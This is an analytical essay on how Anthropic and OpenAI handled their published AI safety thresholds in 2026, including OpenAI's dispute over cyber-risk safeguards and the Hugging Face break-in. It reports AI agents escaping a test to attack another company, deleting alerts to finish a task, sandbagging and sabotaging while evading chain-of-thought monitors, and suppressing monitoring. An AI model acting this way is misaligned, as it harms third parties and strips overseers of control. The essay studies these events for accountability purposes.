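Defenders could point out that the policy had never been unconditional. A footnote in earlier versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. They could also point out that the policy had led Anthropic to build and keep the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Karnofsky, who had made the general case for if-then commitments in 2024, was by then working at Anthropic and defended the new version.

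Their best argument is that Anthropic was honest. It could have nominally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Reagan had used a similar workaround in 1987, when he certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device while its plant was making bomb-grade uranium. Because Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, it is easier to argue for a law to replace it.

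That is a good reason to announce the change openly, but it doesn't make the change harmless. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people doubted future American commitments about as much after a broken promise of restraint as after a dropped threat. If the same is true of companies, the rewrite will most damage the credibility of Anthropic's next promise about a model it doesn't yet have.

### Five months of new wording

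Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times by July 2026, mostly to redefine thresholds. The original text placed the research threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant twice as much progress or twice as much output from each researcher. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, released in April, that it meant twice as much progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which companies use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

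Under the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross the line if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. They do not cross it if AI tools only keep progress steady. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3 without those tools, and the tools bring it back up to 9. The tools then account for half of all progress, measured in the same way, but the models have not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that only an accelerating trend signals runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

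Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The new wording is much clearer about who is getting help and what kind. It also probably raises the threshold, since a model can help an expert a great deal without being able to replace one.

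Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 weakened it by narrowing the group of staff entitled to a fully unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

In a sentence that became important later, Anthropic made explicit in the April revision that it could pause in circumstances its written commitments didn't cover, and added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

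### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic used that freedom in the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of that letter.

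On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he wrote that the company had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and needed time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards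 caught up.

The delay was almost certainly discretionary. The announcement mentions no capability threshold, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The written commitments do not seem to have required the delay either. They apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when all its competitors are demonstrably safe, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" on the grounds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

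The delay's effect is disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company continues the practice.

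A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to other expensive steps, such as moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety. In Fearon's terms, the delay is mostly a sunk cost. It is evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously now, but it doesn't tie the company's hands when the next model is due.

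The delay closely resembles the old policy's requirement to stop training until security was good enough. Anthropic can evidently pause without being required to, and it did so nine months after arguing that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe. This weakens the claim that the rewrite removed all restraint. It also weakens Anthropic's argument that it couldn't promise to pause alone, at least for pauses of a few weeks.

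But an outsider could have used the old rule to judge when training should stop and when it could restart. The November announcement gives a date and a general aim but no test for whether Anthropic has reached the higher standard. Anthropic has begun giving some outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and they may be able to see how much its security has improved by January, but they would need the standard in writing to judge whether it has improved enough.

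## OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold and California law, February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it would treat the model as having crossed its published "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's written standard, the crossing obliged the company to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI said it did not. If the critics were right, the company might face a fine under a new California law.

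### What High and Critical require

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It chose abilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021.

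Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at Critical creates a danger with no precedent. At High, OpenAI must secure the model during development and have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and guard against misuse by customers. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

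Cybersecurity is the only category in which the High level carries the misalignment requirement. OpenAI reasoned that a model good at hacking might escape its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or get around the monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. An outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard for safeguards "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would satisfy that requirement.

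### A crossing that OpenAI conceded

OpenAI had expected the crossing for months. Its safety report on an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, predicted that models would reach High "in the near future". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach that level. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November.

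OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new model, describes three tests. The first used capture-the-flag exercises. In the second, the model had to find and exploit flaws in real web applications, and in the third, it had to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and became the first OpenAI model to pass all three tests.

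OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a real target. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security firm. OpenAI therefore said it had no "definitive evidence" of a crossing but could not rule one out. The activation was precautionary, and OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's policy at the time, did not explicitly require it. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

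To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some users to verify their identity. It also delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software. Testers found six techniques that consistently got past the main monitor, but OpenAI decided its other safeguards were strong enough to go ahead.

### The disputed condition

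The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, said OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that this model didn't need them because they applied only to models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous.

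The disputed passage is in a table in the framework, where one column describes each risk and the next lists the safeguards required.

| Passage | Wording | Is autonomy a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks | Yes, for the danger |
| Framework, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | Not mentioned |
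| System card | Safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" | Yes, for the safeguards |

OpenAI applied a condition from its description of the danger to its own obligation. One argument for this is that people often interpret a rule by its purpose, and a model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to cause the danger described. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any model that has reached High.

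But an appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's interpretation hard to accept. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards were sufficient, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement by demonstrating that a model lacked autonomy. Under its February interpretation, the requirement didn't apply to such a model, so OpenAI had no safeguards case to make.

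The critics had the better argument about the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), which gives the Midas Project's side, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI had at least two months to do so after it began planning for High models.

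### Showing that a model lacks autonomy

Even on its own interpretation, OpenAI needed grounds to think GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests had found no such ability and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

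OpenAI was using different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It would add safeguards for hacking unless it could rule out a dangerous ability, but for autonomy it would wait for evidence that the model had one. If tests left a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous ability in each area, OpenAI would therefore add safeguards only for hacking.

The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy gives a cyberattack as an example of what a model might carry out without human direction. The company said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyberattacks from start to finish, which makes it hard to be confident that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The overlap is only partial, because a model could reach High just by finding security flaws for a human attacker or by running an attack too short to count as long-range.

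The other evidence in the system card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated network, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI hadn't intended to allow this and fixed the flaw, but the model kept trying similar things.

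Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of deceptive behaviour. It also found that the model was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that this might weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI had made this kind of argument about autonomy.

In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It projected the trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions and still judged the risk low for the threats it considered, though it couldn't rule out a sudden jump. The report makes it more plausible that OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex was safe, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

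OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only by reviewing activity afterwards. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on the risks of internal use would require. If the critics' interpretation is correct, the monitoring was not enough by OpenAI's own account.

### What Senate Bill 53 changes

Before 2026, breaking a promise like this could damage OpenAI's reputation but broke no law written for safety frameworks. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

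The law makes a company's promise enforceable, but the company writes the promise and can change it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. If OpenAI had openly deleted the misalignment requirement in January, it could probably have released the same model with the same safeguards without facing this accusation.

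The penalties are also small. Gallagher gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, compared with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law might well have hurt it more than the fine. But no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The office does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), but that case arose from the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public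 nuisance. Its allegations include that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company's safety promises can therefore be used against it in court under laws much older than Senate Bill 53.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

In the system card, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. It was working on a rewrite in August but didn't appear to have published it by the end of November. The ambiguity it acknowledged in February was apparently still there in September, when it placed a later model at Critical.

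OpenAI changed its practice more than its written policy. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model that the company had trained to work for long periods and given to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. These failures show that OpenAI's tests could miss dangerous behaviour in a model that works alone for long periods, which is a reason to distrust a safety argument based on proxy tests. They don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because it was a different model.

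Later that month, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's normal practice for internal use. That is close to what the critics had asked for in February. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents contributed more to the change than the dispute over the wording or the threat of a fine.

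### Does legal force make promises clearer or vaguer?

A law like Senate Bill 53 gives companies some reason to write their safety frameworks clearly. Staff need to know what they have to do, and a company that relies on a convenient interpretation after a release may appear to have misled the public. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and a company might fear the same treatment for its framework. But the law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because an attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a specific promise.

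So far, companies seem to have responded by keeping their most specific promises out of the documents they wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI now uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Senate Bill 53. It is unclear whether it already did so in February, when the public argument was about the Preparedness Framework. The newer document defines its second tier for hacking in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. But at that tier, OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The document omits the earlier framework's specific requirement for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use.

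Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher describes the document as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Both companies defined the capability in some detail but left the response vague. This combination suits Kennedy's kind of threat better than it suits a company's promise about its own conduct.

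Two companies are a small sample, and both still publish their more detailed voluntary policies. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's flexibility may be a strength, because AI changes too quickly for legislators to set technical standards. That is a good reason to let companies choose their safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them wait until after a crossing to choose them.

If OpenAI writes its February interpretation into the framework, the rule will be clearer but will cover fewer models. Unless OpenAI also develops a reliable test for long-range autonomy, the next dispute will be over whether a model has it.

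## OpenAI's "Critical" threshold after the Hugging Face break-in, July to November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several outside experts said the models had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, at which the company had promised to stop development. OpenAI never classified those models as Critical. On 1 September it classified another model, Astra, as Critical, and it released Astra two days later. The company paused parts of its training several times that summer and autumn, mostly because of incidents and only partly because of the threshold.

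### What OpenAI promised to do at Critical

Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra steps to defend it.

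OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Because OpenAI only had to specify these measures, its promise was weaker than Anthropic's old policy, which promised a pause until the company had implemented the required security. If OpenAI had already written its standards when a model reached Critical, the halt could end immediately.

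The framework also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI would still break a promise if it wrote standards and then ignored them. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse the decision.

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standards for Critical, the level that called for the framework's most drastic response. The framework's appendix of example safeguards covers only High, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

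### The break-in as a crossing report

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. According to Fortune, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. They were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

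On 25 July Fortune reported the views of three people who thought OpenAI's models had crossed the Critical threshold or wanted to know why they hadn't. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that by "a plain reading" of the threshold, the models had crossed it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

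OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the designation. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

Johnston also pointed out that OpenAI could dispute the crossing because the definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels". The flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind, which give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. The word "many" in the definition also weakens the critics' case, since one break-in can't show that a model could defeat many critical systems.

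But both phrases appear only in the part of the definition about finding flaws. The part about attack strategies fits the break-in better. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they planned and carried out the attack themselves. OpenAI's description of the risk gives attacks that use new zero-days as an example of a novel operation, and the July attack used a new zero-day.

The main remaining doubt is whether the targets were "hardened". KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, compared Hugging Face's credentials and main database to a bank vault, since such assets are normally well protected. However, the models got in partly with stolen credentials, which doesn't necessarily mean they defeated the defenses. The critics' case was therefore strong but not conclusive. OpenAI had admitted the main facts, so the dispute was almost entirely about what the threshold's wording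 meant.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. In a post on 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical and said Astra had taken no part in the break-in. This implies that OpenAI had not designated the unreleased model from July as Critical either. OpenAI did not explain why in either post.

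### A test under the wrong safeguards

The break-in also exposed a difficulty with measuring dangerous capabilities. To find the limits of a model's abilities, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, as its framework requires. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products were off in July for this reason. OpenAI believes these safeguards would have prevented the attack.

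A company that uses capability thresholds therefore has to do something risky to learn whether a model has crossed one. Until it has the result, it may treat the model as less dangerous than it is. The framework partly allows for this by requiring OpenAI to add safeguards during development to any model it forecasts will reach Critical, but that works only if the forecast doesn't underestimate the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

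A crossing report based on an incident can correct such a mistake. OpenAI had not treated the July models as Critical after testing. Outsiders could not have run those tests themselves, but they could compare the admitted attack with the published definition of Critical.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. OpenAI had activated safeguards as a precaution for GPT-5.3-Codex in February too, but this time they applied to development as well as release.

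Astra work that met the new requirements could continue, and OpenAI described the measures as a way for further development to happen "safely and securely".

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work with Astra. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

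Under the new monitoring, automated systems check a model's activity and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the apparent breach is serious and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. The July attack lasted about 60 hours. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

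In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite prompted by models approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023.

On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws along the way. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser and, separately, went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

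The last result is the kind of deep control that Johnston thought the July attack might have lacked. Even so, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. OpenAI's published examples involve a browser, one of the programs inside browsers, and an operating system, which a strict reading might not count as "many" critical systems. Its summary of the finding also left out the phrase "of all severity levels". Unlike in February, OpenAI didn't interpret its framework in the way that required least of it.

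OpenAI's finding was also more useful to others than a precautionary one. Anthropic had complained that its own uncertainty gave governments and competitors little reason to act. After 1 September, governments and competitors had a plain statement from a leading developer that it had built a model with a capability it considered a new kind of danger. A sceptic might answer that the statement was also good advertising, and that OpenAI made it only when it was ready to release the product.

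### What OpenAI halted

The table lists the main interruptions to OpenAI's work and the reason it gave for each. The last row comes from *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the break-in | Frontier models running in its research clusters with the ability to execute code or reach the internet | The break-in |
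| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Critical ability could not be ruled out |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Testing safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

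Only the 7 August measures depended explicitly on the threshold. In its 18 August post, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down generally, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on dates that it largely controlled. The promise applied once a model reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that Astra might have done so. On 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, it restarted the large training run. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly acknowledged having a Critical model without also saying that it had adequate protection.

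An innocent explanation is that the tests took more than three weeks and engineers improved security in the meantime, which is roughly how precautionary activation should work. But a company that decides when a finding is final can also delay finalizing it until it would no longer have to stop.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI had "specified" the necessary standards. It said in August that it had defined stronger security requirements, and its posts describe many individual measures. The appendix for High sets out what safeguards might support a claim of safety and how to test them, but OpenAI did not publish an equivalent for Critical. It may have written one internally, in which case it could have met the literal terms of its promise without stopping all development of Astra.

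### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later to people doing defensive work. OpenAI accepted that the restriction would slow some legitimate security work, and that its monitoring might interrupt tasks unrelated to hacking.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one in eight attempts would succeed about half the time. OpenAI therefore added classifiers and monitoring to back up the refusals.

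OpenAI tested for harmful actions by the model itself in a simulation based on the July incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra when customers use it with tools, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

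According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could avoid detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI noted that it had instructed the model to behave this way, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

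Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain the limits of its alignment tests. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should take into account signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. It also clarified how the simulation based on the July incident related to Astra's training. The qualifications are sensible, but they concern evidence OpenAI had already used to justify the release.

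In the system card, OpenAI also repeated the idea behind the February dispute, writing that it needed safeguards for internal use because of Astra's hacking skills "and ability to act autonomously". At Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not a model is autonomous, so the autonomy condition made no difference for Astra. It could still matter for a future model at High.

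### The September pause and the turn to safety cases

The pause from 20 September to 1 October seems to have been the broadest of the year, since it covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came closer to "halt further development" than anything OpenAI did when it designated Astra. But OpenAI paused because a research model had gained limited internet access, not because a model had reached a threshold.

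OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It had also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

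A capability threshold applies only if the developer thinks a model may be near it. A review at every stage doesn't depend on that judgment, so it might have caught the model that OpenAI underestimated in July. But outsiders can compare an incident with a published definition, as Calvin and Johnston did, while they can't easily say that a company has failed to meet the standard of a safety case they haven't seen. OpenAI also both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it.

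The controls are still imperfect. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards for Critical models, so these weaknesses affect whether the safeguards are sufficient.

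### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. He argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The suit doesn't appear to rest on the Critical threshold. The introduction to the complaint mentions neither the Preparedness Framework nor Senate Bill 53. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, which could include the framework, but the promises described in the introduction are about secure testing and robust monitoring, not about when OpenAI would stop development.

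The state would probably find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring than that it should have halted. It can point to an attack that OpenAI learned about from the victim, and it also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. To prove that OpenAI should have halted, the state would need to show that a model met a definition containing words like "many" and "hardened", and that OpenAI had not specified suitable standards.

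OpenAI's separate document for complying with state and European law is little help with the threshold either. It covers released models, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI said when it published the document in May that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The promise to halt may be one of those practices.

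Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, and to make it return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua says it had publicly disclosed 27 of them. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI misled. Orders to change how OpenAI works would probably matter more than the penalties, because they could legally bind the company to a promise that it can now rewrite.

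OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He cited the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the break-in.

### Did the threshold gain force or give way?

OpenAI's conduct in August is good evidence that the threshold constrained the company. It tied specific restrictions on Astra to the possibility of a Critical finding, and it later made that finding even though its own wording would have allowed it not to. It accepted extra computing expenses and delays, and it withheld features that customers would presumably have paid for. OpenAI could have avoided much of this if it had not taken the threshold seriously.

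The break-in makes it hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to the threshold. After its models attacked another company, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to stop and secure its systems even if it had never published a framework. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and some clearly weren't. But the break-in and the Astra results came within weeks of each other, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the response.

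There is also evidence that the threshold did not hold. OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical, so an observer could reasonably suspect that it was changing the rule because the rule had begun to apply. The rewrite alone doesn't prove this, since OpenAI had called the framework a "living document" since first publishing it in December 2023 and had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the text before any model reached Critical. It also doesn't appear to have published the new version by the end of November, so it released Astra under the old wording.

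OpenAI's handling of its promised halt is a better reason for doubt. It had said it would halt further development, but it paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. That may have been a reasonable way to handle the danger, and the wording arguably permitted it, but most readers of the framework would have expected a much larger interruption.

The threshold seems to have influenced how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but there is little sign that it influenced whether OpenAI would do so. It had even less effect on the models that outsiders had accused of crossing it. The break-in changed OpenAI's conduct, but the claim that those models were Critical led to no finding or public explanation.

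The rewritten framework should provide better evidence. If OpenAI keeps Critical at roughly Astra's level and requires working safeguards before development continues, the threshold will have survived and become stricter. If it moves Critical above Astra, or replaces the halt with a general duty to use good judgement, the suspicion about the rewrite will look justified.

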